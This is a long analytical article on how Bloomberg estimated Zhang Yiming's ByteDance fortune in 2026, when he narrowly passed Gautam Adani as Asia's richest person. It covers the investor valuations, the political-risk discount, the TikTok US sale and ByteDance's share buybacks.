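# Zhang Yiming's rise to Asia's richest person in 2026

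## Zhang Yiming, ByteDance and the September 2026 ranking

Zhang Yiming is the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese technology company behind the video apps TikTok and Douyin. In September 2026, at age 43, he became Asia's richest person for the first time, according to the Bloomberg Billionaires Index. The index ranks the world's richest people by estimated net worth, and Bloomberg updates it at the close of each trading day in New York (Scroll, *Gautam Adani overtakes Mukesh Ambani to become Asia’s richest man*). Bloomberg reported the change on September 16. The Spanish version of its story, *El multimillonario desarrollador de TikTok desbanca a Adani como el más rico* (Sebastian and Yeung, 2026), presented it as part of a wider shift, with fortunes tied to AI passing those from traditional industry.

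The margin was tiny. Zhang had about $105.5 billion, and Gautam Adani, the Indian ports and energy magnate whom he displaced, had about $104.8 billion. After them came a long drop. Yadav, in *TikTok Founder Zhang Yiming Overtakes Gautam Adani*, lists the next names in Asia:

- Mukesh Ambani, chairman of the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries, $81.3 billion
- Tadashi Yanai, founder of the Japanese clothing chain Uniqlo, $63.7 billion
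- Zhong Shanshan, the Chinese bottled-water billionaire, $59.1 billion
- Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank, $53.9 billion
- Robin Zeng, chairman of the Chinese battery maker CATL, $52.2 billion

Hindustan Times' *Gautam Adani no longer richest Asian. This businessman has overtaken him* (2026) reported the same day that Zhang ranked 18th in the world and Adani 20th. The American broker Thomas Peterffy, also with about $105 billion, ranked between them.

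Zhang's $0.7 billion lead over Adani is small and uncertain. Nearly all of his fortune is his stake in ByteDance, which is unlisted, so Bloomberg has to estimate what the stake is worth. Adani's wealth rises and falls with listed shares, which have a market price every working day. If Bloomberg's estimate of ByteDance's value had been 0.7% lower, Adani would have stayed in first place.

### The other list

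By early November some headlines had Zhang back in second place, but they referred to a different ranking, the Real-Time Billionaires list of the American magazine Forbes. On November 2, shares in Reliance rose almost 12% and added $8.5 billion to Ambani's fortune, according to *他超越张一鸣，成为亚洲首富* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). That took him to $88.8 billion on Forbes's list, where Zhang had $84 billion. Gupta (2026), in *Mukesh Ambani becomes Asia's richest person again, overtakes TikTok owner Zhang Yiming*, gives their world ranks as 23rd and 25th. The change came entirely from Ambani's gains, which Free Press Journal's *Mukesh Ambani Becomes Asia's Richest Person With $88.8 Billion Net Worth* links to record quarterly results at Reliance and the stock market debut of its subsidiary Jio Platforms.

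This evidence does not show who led Bloomberg's index in November or December. Bloomberg estimated Ambani's fortune at $81.3 billion in mid-September. Adding the $8.5 billion from November 2 would bring it to about $90 billion, some $15 billion less than Zhang's September figure. Ambani was therefore unlikely to be first on Bloomberg's list. But this calculation leaves out all other changes over those seven weeks, including changes in Adani's shares, so Zhang may no longer have been first.

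Bloomberg's and Forbes's estimates can differ widely, and the gap varies from person to person. In early June Bloomberg put Adani's wealth at $117.4 billion. A few days later, IANS's *Gautam Adani is richest in Asia with net worth at $89.2 billion* (2026) reported a Forbes estimate more than $28 billion lower. Their estimates for Ambani were close, at $86.9 billion from Bloomberg and $88 billion from Forbes. Until SoftBank's shares fell that week, Forbes ranked Masayoshi Son as the richest person in Asia, while Bloomberg ranked Adani first. The title of Asia's richest person therefore depends on the list and the date, and Zhang held it on Bloomberg's list in mid-September 2026.

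### The founder, his stake and his votes

Before ByteDance, Zhang worked at the travel portal Kuxun, at Microsoft and at a property search site, 99fang.com. He started ByteDance in a Beijing apartment in 2012 (Bloomberg calls him a co-founder). According to Yadav, he saw early that smartphones would change how people come across things to read and watch. ByteDance used machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules) to choose content for each person, while other services relied on users' searches or social connections.

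ByteDance's first success was Toutiao, a news aggregator. It then moved into short video, with Douyin for China and TikTok for other countries. It also bought Musical.ly, a similar app, and merged it into TikTok, which helped make TikTok popular worldwide. *Billionaire TikTok founder is now the richest person in all of Asia* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that more than a billion people now use TikTok every day, and hundreds of millions use Douyin.

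Zhang stepped down as chief executive in 2021 to concentrate on long-term strategy, corporate culture and social responsibility, according to Asia News Network's *ByteDance founder becomes China’s richest person* (2025). According to Devadasan's *TikTok billionaire Zhang Yiming overtakes Gautam Adani to become Asia’s richest person*, he told employees that he was not very social and preferred being online, reading, listening to music and thinking about future possibilities. He has kept a low profile, so his part in the company's decisions since 2021 is hard to judge from outside, but some analysts credit him personally with its direction. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told Bloomberg that Zhang "continued to double down on AI investment".

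He would not need a title to do so. Zhang owns about 21% of ByteDance but reportedly holds more than 50% of the voting rights. This is possible because a company can issue shares that carry different numbers of votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder owns 21 of them. If each of the founder's shares carries four votes and every other share carries one, the founder has a majority, with 84 votes to everyone else's 79. (The four votes are an illustration, not ByteDance's actual arrangement.) The founder still receives 21% of any dividends, or of the money from a sale of the company.

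Net worth is an estimate of what a person's possessions would sell for, minus debts, so only Zhang's 21% stake in ByteDance counts, not his share of the votes. His votes let him choose directors or block a sale, but they don't entitle him to more of the proceeds. If ByteDance became worth $100 billion more, his stake would gain $21 billion whether he held 51% of the votes or 90%. A buyer might pay extra for shares that came with control, but that doesn't justify counting the votes as property. Doing so would put Zhang at around $250 billion, which is closer to a measure of his control than of his wealth.

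### How the figure reached $105.5 billion

Bloomberg began tracking Zhang's wealth in March 2019, when it estimated $13 billion. The figure has since grown about eightfold. The table shows his wealth over time in billions of dollars and includes his two Indian rivals for 2026, when the three changed places in the ranking.

| Date | Zhang | Zhang's place in Asia | Adani | Ambani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
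| March 2019 | 13.0 | – | – | – |
| March 2025 | 57.5 | third (first in China) | – | – |
| April 2026 | 68.7 | third | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| June 2026 | 92.8 | second | 117.4 | 86.9 |
| September 2026 | 105.5 | first | 104.8 | 81.3 |

Zhang's wealth figure stays nearly still for weeks or months and then jumps. In June it rose by more than $24 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *TikTok billionaire usurps Ambani as Asia’s second-richest person*, which carried Bloomberg's story. Subtracting that gain from his June total of $92.8 billion gives almost exactly his April figure, reported in Curly Tales' *Gautam Adani Beats Mukesh Ambani To Become Asia’s Richest Person*. He gained more than $12 billion in September, so he must have begun that month with about $93 billion, hardly more than in June.

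Bloomberg's estimate of Zhang's fortune jumps when it takes in new valuations of ByteDance. Most of these come from investor marks, the values that investors such as mutual funds assign to unlisted shares they hold, without having to sell any. In March 2025, new valuations from investors added more than $10 billion to Zhang's figure and made him the richest person in China, ahead of Zhong Shanshan and of Ma Huateng, who runs the internet company Tencent. The June and September revisions both used valuations from the American fund managers BlackRock, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, though in June Bloomberg also reduced its discount for political risk, after ByteDance completed the sale of TikTok's US business. The three revisions account for about $46 billion of the roughly $58 billion that Zhang gained from just before the first of them to September 2026.

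The timing of Zhang's rise to first place is weak evidence of what ByteDance was doing that month. The company's business presumably grew in July and August too, while the estimate of his fortune barely changed. The estimate changed in September because Bloomberg used new values that fund managers had put on their ByteDance shares.

### Adani's part in the change

Zhang would not have taken first place in Asia if Adani's fortune had not fallen. Adani had overtaken Ambani only in April, after a sustained rally in his group's shares, as ETV Bharat's *Gautam Adani Overtakes Mukesh Ambani To Become Asia's Richest* (2026) reported. By early June Adani had $117.4 billion, and if he had kept it, Zhang's $105.5 billion would have been almost $12 billion short.

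Between early June and mid-September, Zhang gained $12.7 billion and Adani lost $12.6 billion. Adani's lead of $24.6 billion became a lead of $0.7 billion for Zhang, with Zhang's gain and Adani's loss each accounting for about half of the change.

That calculation depends on the June figure for Adani, which varied between reports. The correct figure is almost certainly $117.4 billion, which appears in Bloomberg's own story and, credited to the index, in The National's *TikTok billionaire overtakes Mukesh Ambani as Asia's second richest person* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *TikTok owner Zhang Yiming becomes Asia’s second-richest person* (2026), a digest of a story from the broadcaster BOL News, gave about $97.9 billion. On that figure, Adani would have grown richer over the summer, and Zhang would have overtaken him purely by rising faster. The digest matches Bloomberg on Zhang ($92.8 billion)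 and Ambani ($86.9 billion) and differs only on Adani. The source of its $97.9 billion figure is unclear, and the number doesn't match Forbes's figure from that week either.

The September ranking only partly supports the idea that AI wealth overtook industrial wealth. Zhang did pass an industrialist, Adani, and investors' hopes for AI may well have raised ByteDance's value. But half of the reversal came from a fall in Adani's fortune, which ByteDance's chatbot did not obviously cause. The growth in Zhang's own fortune is therefore stronger evidence about AI than his first place in the ranking.

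### Two senses in which ByteDance is an AI company

Even that growth is hard to attribute, because ByteDance works with two quite different kinds of AI.

Toutiao, Douyin and TikTok depend on an older kind of algorithm, the recommendation algorithm, which picks the videos or articles each user sees but doesn't create them. Broadly, such a system records what people watch to the end, what they skip and what they like or share. From the records of many users, a model learns to predict how a person will respond to a video they haven't seen yet. The app scores a pool of candidates this way and shows the ones with the best predictions. It then adds the person's response to the record, so later predictions can draw on slightly more data.

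Generative AI produces text, images or video on request, using models trained on very large amounts of such material. ByteDance's best-known examples are Doubao, the most used chatbot in China, and Seedance, a family of video-generating models.

Bloomberg has reported, as Burleigh notes, that ByteDance can use data from its social media apps to train its AI models. *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming’s ascent to Asia’s richest reflects China’s AI monetization* (Zhang Weilan, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites analysts who believe Chinese companies are converting long-standing strengths in content distribution, data and user numbers into AI products. If they are right, it may not be possible to divide ByteDance's value cleanly between AI and social media.

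How much of Zhang's fortune comes from AI depends on how broadly the term is defined. In the broad sense, almost all of it does, because ByteDance has used machine learning since its early days to choose what people see. But that was equally true in 2019, so it can't explain why his fortune rose so fast in 2026. Generative AI can't have contributed to the $13 billion that Zhang already had in March 2019, years before Doubao existed. Its share of the $92.5 billion he has gained since then is debatable, as TikTok and its advertising business were also growing. Fortune's headline on Burleigh's article says that Zhang gained $92 billion "thanks to AI", but the article itself calls AI one of the biggest drivers of his wealth, a more modest claim that is much easier to defend.

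Two questions remain. The first is how reliable the $105.5 billion figure is, given that the stake has no market price and fund managers' estimates can move the figure by $12 billion in a month. The second is how much lower it would be if ByteDance had its video feeds and advertisers but no chatbot or video generator.

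## How Bloomberg put a figure on Zhang's fortune

ByteDance has no share price, so Bloomberg starts from other people's estimates of what the company is worth. It averages them and takes off a percentage for political and legal risk, called the risk discount here. Then it multiplies the result by the part of the company that Zhang owns:

fortune = average valuation × (1 − risk discount) × stake

The figures for March 2025, when Zhang first topped Bloomberg's list for China, fit this formula. Nguyen (2025), in *TikTok founder Zhang Yiming overtakes billionaires Zhong Shanshan, Ma Huateng*, reports that Bloomberg had four valuations of ByteDance. Three were investor marks from BlackRock, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price. The fourth was $312 billion, the valuation at which ByteDance was buying back shares from its employees. They averaged $365 billion. The discount at that time was 25% and Zhang owned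 21%, which gives:

$365 billion × 0.75 × 0.21 = $57.5 billion

Bloomberg published the same figure, which suggests that it counted little or nothing besides the ByteDance stake. Nguyen also attributes the whole fortune to that stake.

Zhang may well own assets that Bloomberg's figure doesn't include. Morin, a consultant who has summarized the index's rules, writes that Bloomberg leaves out closely held assets if it cannot verify who owns them. Billionaires or their representatives can respond to questions about the calculation, including about debts.

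Zhang's stake in ByteDance is well documented. In May 2024 ByteDance disclosed its ownership in a lawsuit to overturn the US law that would force it to sell TikTok. Zhang had roughly 21%, global institutions had 58% and employees had the other 21%, according to Fortune (2024). A year earlier, TikTok's chief executive had told Congress that Zhang owned around 20%. Burleigh still gives about 21% for September 2026.

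The 2024 article provides a second check on the formula. It put Zhang's stake at "more than $40 billion" when ByteDance's valuation was $268 billion. At that valuation, a 21% stake would be worth $56 billion before the 25% discount and $42 billion after it.

### Where the investor marks come from

A mutual fund has to value everything it owns each trading day, because investors buy and sell the fund's own shares at a price based on the total. It can use the closing price for listed shares, but ByteDance is unlisted, so the fund's manager has to estimate what a buyer would pay for its shares in an orderly sale. Managers usually consider recent sales of the company's shares, its profits, and the prices of similar listed companies. They may then lower the estimate because unlisted shares are hard to sell.

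Reasonable people can get very different answers this way. ByteDance earned roughly $50 billion in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today. Suppose one fund thinks that a listed company like ByteDance would sell for 15 times its yearly profit, and takes off 25% because ByteDance's shares are unlisted. It would value the company at about $560 billion. A second fund that used 12 times profit and the same deduction would get $450 billion, about $110 billion less. The multiples and the deduction are invented for illustration.

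Outsiders can work out a fund's valuation of ByteDance from the fund's reports. Fortune (2015) reviewed funds that had marked down their technology holdings and found that their reports usually gave the number of shares, the price paid and the current value. Dividing the current value by the number of shares gives a price per share, and multiplying that price by ByteDance's total number of shares gives the company's implied value. In 2024, a price of $180 per share corresponded to a valuation of $300 billion, which implies about 1.67 billion shares. A fund that valued its shares at $250 each would therefore have valued ByteDance at about $417 billion.

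These reports come out at different intervals, and often late. In 2015 Fidelity published its marks every month, while T. Rowe Price and another manager, The Hartford, did so at least twice a year. Those schedules may have changed, but the reports still lag. In February 2025 Bloomberg was using November filings for Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, according to its story in Advisor Perspectives (2025). The sale of TikTok's US business closed in January 2026, but the first filings with marks from after the sale did not appear until late May.

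If the valuations behind Zhang's September 2026 figure were also about three months old, they reflected what ByteDance was worth in June, while Adani's figure used that week's share prices. It is hard to say which of the two men this difference favored.

Estimates of Zhang's fortune can lag far behind ByteDance's value in private trades, as they did when he was 38. Trades at the time implied that the company was worth more than $250 billion. The South China Morning Post put his stake at about a quarter and calculated that it could be worth more than $60 billion, while his known fortune was $44.5 billion.

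Zhang's rank can also change without any revision to the figures for ByteDance. The National notes that someone overtook him after he became China's richest person in 2025, and that he regained the top spot in 2026.

### Why investors disagree about ByteDance

Valuations of ByteDance differed even within the same month. In the November 2024 filings, Fidelity valued the company at more than $410 billion and T. Rowe Price at more than $450 billion, a gap of about 10%. Neither explained its figure, but T. Rowe Price said that the people who value its holdings work independently of those who manage its investments. This is a useful safeguard because a generous valuation makes a fund manager's results look better.

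SoftBank's Vision Fund, another ByteDance investor, valued the company at a little over $400 billion that December. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that SoftBank assigned no value to TikTok's US operations, because the app was supposed to shut down there. It did factor in strong revenue growth and the potential of Doubao, ByteDance's generative AI chatbot. How much of the $400 billion came from Doubao is unknown.

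Valuations of ByteDance differed most in early 2026. General Atlantic, an American investment firm, valued the company at $550 billion, according to The Standard's *ByteDance valued at 550 billion in proposed share sale by General Atlantic*. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that HSG, formerly Sequoia Capital China, was moving ByteDance shares from its older funds into a new one at a valuation of $350 billion to $370 billion.

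Both firms know ByteDance well, and General Atlantic's chief executive sits on its board, but each also had an interest in the valuation. General Atlantic was preparing to sell some of its shares, and a high valuation would help it ask for a high price. HSG was raising money for the new fund, and a low valuation would make the fund more attractive to investors. These motives don't prove that either figure was wrong, but they are reasons to be careful with any single figure.

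Averaging reduces the effect of one odd estimate, but the result depends on which estimates Bloomberg includes, and that selection has changed over time. In March 2025 Bloomberg included the employee buyback. The other three valuations averaged about $383 billion, and using only those would have made Zhang's fortune $2.8 billion higher. In June 2026 Bloomberg used valuations from HSG, General Atlantic and the three fund managers. Reports of the September revision name only the fund managers.

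### The discount for political risk

Bloomberg introduced a 25% discount after the US House of Representatives voted in March 2024 to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app, according to Free Malaysia Today. President Joe Biden signed the measure into law in April 2024, giving ByteDance 270 days to sell. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and ByteDance briefly took TikTok offline in the US. President Donald Trump then postponed enforcement several times while his administration negotiated a sale.

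Bloomberg kept the 25% discount through all of these events, including the sale itself. It lowered the discount to 10% on June 2, 2026, more than four months after the deal closed, taking into account both the sale and new valuations that investors had published in late May.

The 25% discount may have been too high. A quarter of $365 billion is $91 billion, but analysts had expected TikTok's whole US business to sell for between $35 billion and $40 billion, according to NDTV's *ByteDance To Get 50% Profit From US TikTok Under Trump Deal* (2025), another Bloomberg story. So in March 2025 Bloomberg was deducting more than twice the expected value of the US business, as if a ban were certain and would do as much damage again to the rest of ByteDance.

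Bloomberg may also have counted the risk of a US ban on TikTok twice. A mark is supposed to be what a well-informed buyer would pay, and any buyer in 2025 knew about that risk, so fund managers had presumably allowed for it already. SoftBank certainly had, though its figure was not among the four that Bloomberg averaged that March. If those four also included the risk, Bloomberg applied its 25% discount to a price that was already lower because of it.

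The best defense of the discount is probably that the funds' published values lag behind events. A ban could have taken effect overnight without showing up in those values for months. Bloomberg has to publish a number every day, so it might prefer to be cautious. That is a fair argument for some discount, but it doesn't support 25% or any other specific figure.

It is also unclear why 10% remained after June. Political attention did continue. On May 29, four days before Bloomberg's change, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to Oracle complaining that TikTok's new US company had disclosed little about how it was guarding against Chinese manipulation of the algorithm.

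### What ByteDance sold and what it kept

The sale closed on January 22, 2026, and created a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, with a majority-American board of seven. *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, a press release from the private equity firm Silver Lake, lists three managing investors: Silver Lake itself, the software company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. The table combines their shares with those in a staff memo reported by Lv (2025) in *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*.

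| Owner | Share of the joint venture |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 15% |
| Silver Lake | 15% |
| MGX | 15% |
| Other new investors | about 5% |
| Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors | 30.1% |
| ByteDance | 19.9% |

ByteDance is the largest single shareholder in the US venture, with a stake just under the 20% that the law allows. General Atlantic, one of the firms whose valuations Bloomberg used in June, is among the existing investors and has an affiliate with a share in the venture.

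The deal valued the joint venture at around $14 billion. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) calls this extremely low, since analysts estimate that TikTok's US advertising alone brings in about that much every year. Oracle valued its 15% stake at about $2 billion in its accounts, Parameter (2026) reports, which implies a similar total of $13 billion to $14 billion. But Oracle had bought the stake only weeks before, so its valuation probably reflects the price it paid and is weak evidence of what the business could earn.

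Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, suggests that the joint venture's limited responsibilities may explain why so little money changed hands. The venture protects US users' data, checks the app's code, moderates content and retrains the recommendation algorithm on US data. Separate US companies owned by ByteDance keep e-commerce, advertising and marketing, which are TikTok's main source of revenue. ByteDance also keeps the rights to the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture for a fee.

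An earlier version of the terms suggests how much income ByteDance might keep. In September 2025, during the talks, people familiar with them told Bloomberg that ByteDance might receive 20% of the revenue the algorithm generated, and then about 20% of the remaining profit. On revenue of $20 billion, the fee would be as much as $4 billion. If the US business made a profit of $10 billion before paying that fee (an assumed figure), $6 billion would remain, and ByteDance's 20% share would be $1.2 billion. Its total of $5.2 billion would be 52% of the original profit, which fits the sources' estimate of "50% or more". The final terms may be different, and ByteDance could earn more under them if it keeps most of the advertising income.

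The sale removed a serious threat to Zhang's fortune and cost ByteDance only part of its US income, so some reduction in the discount was clearly justified.

### The June revaluation

In June 2026 Bloomberg changed both the discount and the marks, which raised its estimate of Zhang's fortune by about $24 billion, from $68.8 billion to $92.8 billion. Bloomberg's reported figures don't show how much each change contributed, but the formula allows an estimate.

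Before the change, Zhang's figure included 75% of ByteDance's estimated value. Afterwards it included 90%. Going from 75 to 90 is an increase of a fifth, so the lower discount alone would have raised his fortune by 20%:

$68.8 billion × 0.90 / 0.75 = $82.6 billion

That is a gain of about $14 billion. The other $10 billion came from higher valuations of ByteDance. The change in his fortune implies that the average valuation, before any discount, rose from about $437 billion to $491 billion, or 12%.

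The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation, because the two changes multiply each other. If the marks rise first, they add $8.5 billion and the change in the discount adds $15.5 billion. In either order, the change in the discount accounts for around 60% of the gain.

Most of the June increase in Zhang's estimated fortune came from Bloomberg lowering its discount for political risk. That risk had fallen, but the size of the gain is hard to explain by the value of the US business. The lower discount added at least $13.8 billion, while Zhang's 21% of the entire US operation would have been worth $8.4 billion even at $40 billion, the top of the analysts' range.

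Better prospects for Doubao, ByteDance's AI chatbot, may have been one reason investors raised their valuations of the company. But those prospects can't explain Bloomberg's discount, which it introduced because of a bill to ban TikTok and reduced after the sale.

### The September revaluation

The same method gives a less certain breakdown of the September figure. Dividing $105.5 billion by 0.21 gives a value of about $502 billion for ByteDance after the discount. If the discount was still 10%, the average valuation before it was about $558 billion.

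This reconstruction needs three assumptions. The first, that Zhang owns 21%, has good support. The second, that Bloomberg counts no other assets or debts, was apparently true in March 2025 and may still have been true 18 months later. The third, that the 10% discount still applied, is the weakest, because reports of the September revision don't mention a discount. But those reports, like Devadasan, attribute the gain of more than $12 billion to new marks. The June reports had also described the change in the discount prominently, so Bloomberg probably left it unchanged in September.

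The table shows the reconstruction for each date, in billions of dollars. Nguyen reports the $365 billion average, and the later valuations come from working backwards.

| Date | ByteDance before discount | Discount | Zhang's fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 365 | 25% | 57.5 |
| Just before June 2, 2026 | 437 | 25% | 68.8 |
| June 2026 | 491 | 10% | 92.8 |
| September 2026 | 558 | 10% (assumed) | 105.5 |

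Between March 2025 and September 2026, ByteDance's estimated value rose by 53% and Zhang's fortune by 83%. The lower discount accounts for the whole difference.

The size of the discount also determined who ranked first in Asia. The next table applies different discounts to the September valuation of $558 billion. Adani had $104.8 billion and Ambani had $81.3 billion.

| Discount | Zhang's fortune, $ billion | Place in Asia |
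|---|---|---|
| None | 117.2 | first |
| 10% | 105.5 | first |
| 11% | 104.3 | second |
| 25% | 87.9 | second |

With the old discount, Zhang would have been almost $17 billion behind Adani. Even a discount of 11% instead of 10% would have put him second. No available evidence suggests that anyone can estimate ByteDance's political risk precisely enough to tell those two figures apart.

### How much the estimate can bear

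The other inputs are no more precise. ByteDance described Zhang's stake as "roughly" 21%. Bloomberg may have a more exact figure, but a difference of half a percentage point would change his fortune by $2.5 billion, more than three times the $0.7 billion by which he led Adani. A 10% difference in ByteDance's valuation, like the one between Fidelity's and T. Rowe Price's in late 2024, would change his fortune by more than $10 billion.

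If Bloomberg had relied only on General Atlantic's $550 billion valuation from early 2026, with a 10% discount, Zhang's fortune would be $104 billion, just short of Adani's. Using HSG's range of $350 billion to $370 billion with the same discount, he would have between $66 billion and $70 billion and rank third, behind Ambani. Both valuations were months old by September and the firms may have raised them since, so these lower figures are probably too low.

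His place within China is much safer. Zhong Shanshan, the next richest person there on Bloomberg's September list, had $59.1 billion. With a 10% discount, Zhang would fall below that only if ByteDance were worth less than about $313 billion, which is lower than even HSG's range. The Hurun Research Institute also ranked him first on its own yearly list of rich people in China in October, with about $100 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

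The September estimate is therefore good evidence that Zhang was the richest person in China, with a fortune of probably around $100 billion. But he and Adani were too close for this method to show reliably which of them was richer, so it would have been more accurate to call them level.

Even if every investor agreed on a valuation, the value of Zhang's stake would still be uncertain, because the funds' marks are estimates for fairly small holdings and he owns about a fifth of the company. Nobody has tried to sell a stake of that size in ByteDance. Few investors could raise $100 billion, which might lower the price per share even if the buyer paid extra for control. Prices can be hard to predict even for small sales. In November 2025 a block of shares worth roughly $200 million was offered at a valuation of $360 billion, and Bloomberg's *ByteDance’s Valuation Soars to $480 Billion in Share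 Auction* (2025) reports that the winning bidder paid a third more.

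## What ByteDance shares have sold for

Since early 2025, holders have sold or tried to sell ByteDance shares at reported prices that value the whole company at between $312 billion and more than $600 billion. Some of these prices come from buybacks, in which ByteDance offers to buy its own shares at a price it sets. Others come from secondary sales, in which one investor sells existing shares to another.

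| Date | Deal | Who set the price | Valuation, $ billion | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Buyback from US staff at $189.90 a share | ByteDance | 312 | not reported |
| Autumn 2025 | Buyback from employees at $200.41 | ByteDance | over 330 | not reported |
| November 2025 | Bank of China Group Investment to Capital Today | bidders in an auction | 480 | about $270 million |
| February 2026 | General Atlantic to an unnamed buyer | seller | 550 | not reported |
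| April 2026 | Founding shareholder, in talks with several buyers | seller, after strong demand | over 600 | about $900 million |
| June 2026 | Private-market price in a Nikkei Asia column | not reported | over 600 | – |
| October 2026 | Buyback of employees' options at $241.35 | ByteDance | about 400 | not reported |
| November 2026 | Offer to investors at $241.35 | ByteDance | about 400 | up to $6 billion |

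A valuation of $400 billion at $241.35 a share implies about 1.66 billion shares, roughly the same number as in 2024. With that many shares, a valuation of $600 billion would equal about $362 a share, 50% more than ByteDance offered in autumn 2026.

### Buybacks up to 2025

ByteDance has been buying back shares for years, and the price has sometimes fallen. In December 2023 it offered investors up to $5 billion for their shares at about the price its employees were getting, $160 a share, which valued the company at $268 billion. The Star's *TikTok owner ByteDance offers to buy back US$5 billion* (2023) reports that this was about 10% below the valuation in a $3 billion buyback a year earlier. In 2024 the price recovered to roughly $180 a share, or $300 billion for the company.

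In early 2025 ByteDance offered its US staff $189.90 a share, which valued the company at $312 billion. Bloomberg's *ByteDance to buy back US staff shares at US312b valuation* connects the increase with a better outlook for Chinese technology shares. Investors had been buying them since the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and President Xi Jinping had endorsed technology firms the month before. Enthusiasm for AI therefore probably helped ByteDance's price, but much of it was not about ByteDance's own AI. Some investors already valued the company at more than $400 billion, so the gap between ByteDance's own price and outside estimates is not new.

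ByteDance next planned to pay employees $200.41 a share in a buyback due to start in autumn 2025. That was 5.5% more than six months earlier, according to Capital Brief's *TikTok owner ByteDance launches employee buyback valuing it at over US$330b*, which summarizes a Reuters report.

### Sales between investors

Outside buyers soon offered much more. Bank of China Group Investment, an early backer of ByteDance, auctioned a block of ByteDance shares in November 2025. Capital Today, a Chinese venture firm, outbid several others, Bloomberg reported. At the winning valuation of $480 billion, the block, less than 0.06% of ByteDance, would have cost about $267 million.

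Other figures from that winter are hard to reconcile with this one. KrASIA's *General Atlantic sells ByteDance stake* gives a private-market valuation of $500 billion for December. But around January the American technology news site The Information put the valuation on the secondary market at about $330 billion, using data from Caplight, a company that tracks private share sales. That was almost exactly ByteDance's own buyback price. Prices can differ this much because the deals are private. Wang and Wu report for Reuters that investors don't disclose the terms, so a buyer may not know what others have paid.

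According to a February 25, 2026 report, General Atlantic was selling some of its ByteDance shares at a price that valued the company at $550 billion. The firm first invested in 2017, when ByteDance was worth about $20 billion. Some of its funds were near the end of their terms, when a private equity firm has to return money to its investors. General Atlantic hoped to close the sale in March, but it is unclear whether it did, or at what price.

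The reported price matched the firm's own internal valuation, so it would become independent evidence only if a buyer paid it.

In April, someone appeared willing to pay that much. DigitalToday, a South Korean news site, cites a South China Morning Post report that a founding shareholder was selling about $900 million of shares. The seller first sought a price that valued ByteDance at $550 billion, then raised the valuation above $600 billion as buyers showed interest. Several buyers were in talks but had not reached a final deal, and people familiar with the sale thought the price could go higher.

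The valuation above $600 billion appeared again in June, in Henny Sender's column in the Japanese business magazine Nikkei Asia. The summary of the column on 凤凰网 doesn't link the figure to a particular trade. Sender may have been referring to newer sales or to the April price. If it was the April price, all the evidence for a valuation above $600 billion comes from one unfinished sale.

### ByteDance's offers in autumn 2026

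On October 13 ByteDance told its staff that it would buy back options at $241.35 a share before tax, 凤凰网 reported. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and employees earn theirs in batches over several years (this is called vesting). ByteDance limits how many of them each person can sell:

- Options from an employee's main pay package: 50% of a batch once it vests, and another 10% for each full year after that.
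- Options for good performance: all of a vested batch if ByteDance granted them before 2026. For later grants it is 55%, and another 15% for each full year.
- Options paid as a bonus: 50% one year after they first vest, and all of them after two years.

An employee with 1,000 package options that vested two years ago could therefore sell 700. Former employees can also take part, and those who left recently because of business changes get the same price as current staff. ByteDance said the buyback was voluntary and was meant to help people who needed cash.

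A month later ByteDance offered to buy back shares from investors at the same price. The Information first reported the offer, based on a letter to shareholders, in *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*. In The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026), people who had reviewed the proposal said ByteDance would buy up to $6 billion of shares, at a price 20% higher than in a similar program a year before.

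That is about 25 million shares, or 1.5% of the company. At its maximum, the offer would be more than six times as large as the April sale and more than 20 times as large as the November 2025 auction, the only two secondary sales whose size is known.

### Why ByteDance pays less than outside buyers

The simplest reason ByteDance can buy back shares at a low price is that it has no competing bidders. It names a price, which holders can accept or refuse. Employees of unlisted companies usually have few other ways to sell, so someone who needs money for an apartment may accept $241.35 even if they think the shares are worth $300.

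ByteDance's remaining shareholders also gain when the company pays less to buy back shares. Suppose each share is really worth about $337, based on a valuation of $558 billion, the average implied by Bloomberg's September estimate. Buying 25 million shares at $241.35 would then save ByteDance about $2.4 billion. If Zhang sold nothing, about $0.5 billion of this would belong to him through his 21% stake. A low buyback price can therefore make him slightly richer even though it lowers estimates of his fortune.

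A low price can also help with recruiting. An award worth $100,000 contains about 414 shares at $241.35 each, but only 297 at $337. New employees who believe the outside price will see the larger award as a bargain. Starting low also gives the company more room to raise its price every year and avoid another cut like the one in 2023.

*字节跳动4000亿估值回购*, a contributor's opinion piece on the Chinese business site TMTPost (钛媒体), argues that ByteDance keeps its share price low to restrain shareholders' expectations while spending on AI reduces its profits. That is possible, but the piece offers no evidence from inside the company of its motives.

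Outside prices can also be too high. Few ByteDance shares come up for sale, so investors may pay extra to get them. And the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win an auction. If six investors value a company at between $350 billion and $480 billion, its shares sell at a valuation near the top of that range, even though most of the investors think the company is worth less.

Part of the gap might exist because investors in unlisted companies often negotiate rights that employees don't have, and a buyer may pay more for shares with those rights. But this can't explain why ByteDance's own price was low, because in November it offered investors the same price it had offered employees.

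### Which price is the better guide

The best argument for the $400 billion valuation is that ByteDance has offered to buy up to $6 billion of its shares at that valuation, and it knows its accounts and plans better than any outsider. But it has good reasons to offer too little, and an offer alone doesn't show what shareholders think. How many investors accept will be much more informative. If most of them keep their shares, they presumably think ByteDance is worth more than $400 billion, or at least will be soon. Employees' decisions to sell would show less, since many of them simply need the cash.

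The $480 billion price has the advantage of coming from a winning bid against rivals. Bloomberg reported it as a purchase, whereas the reports of higher prices described sales still in progress. But it was for one small block of shares, and it came before the January 2026 sale of TikTok's US business removed a large risk. By September 2026 the price was ten months old and quite possibly too low.

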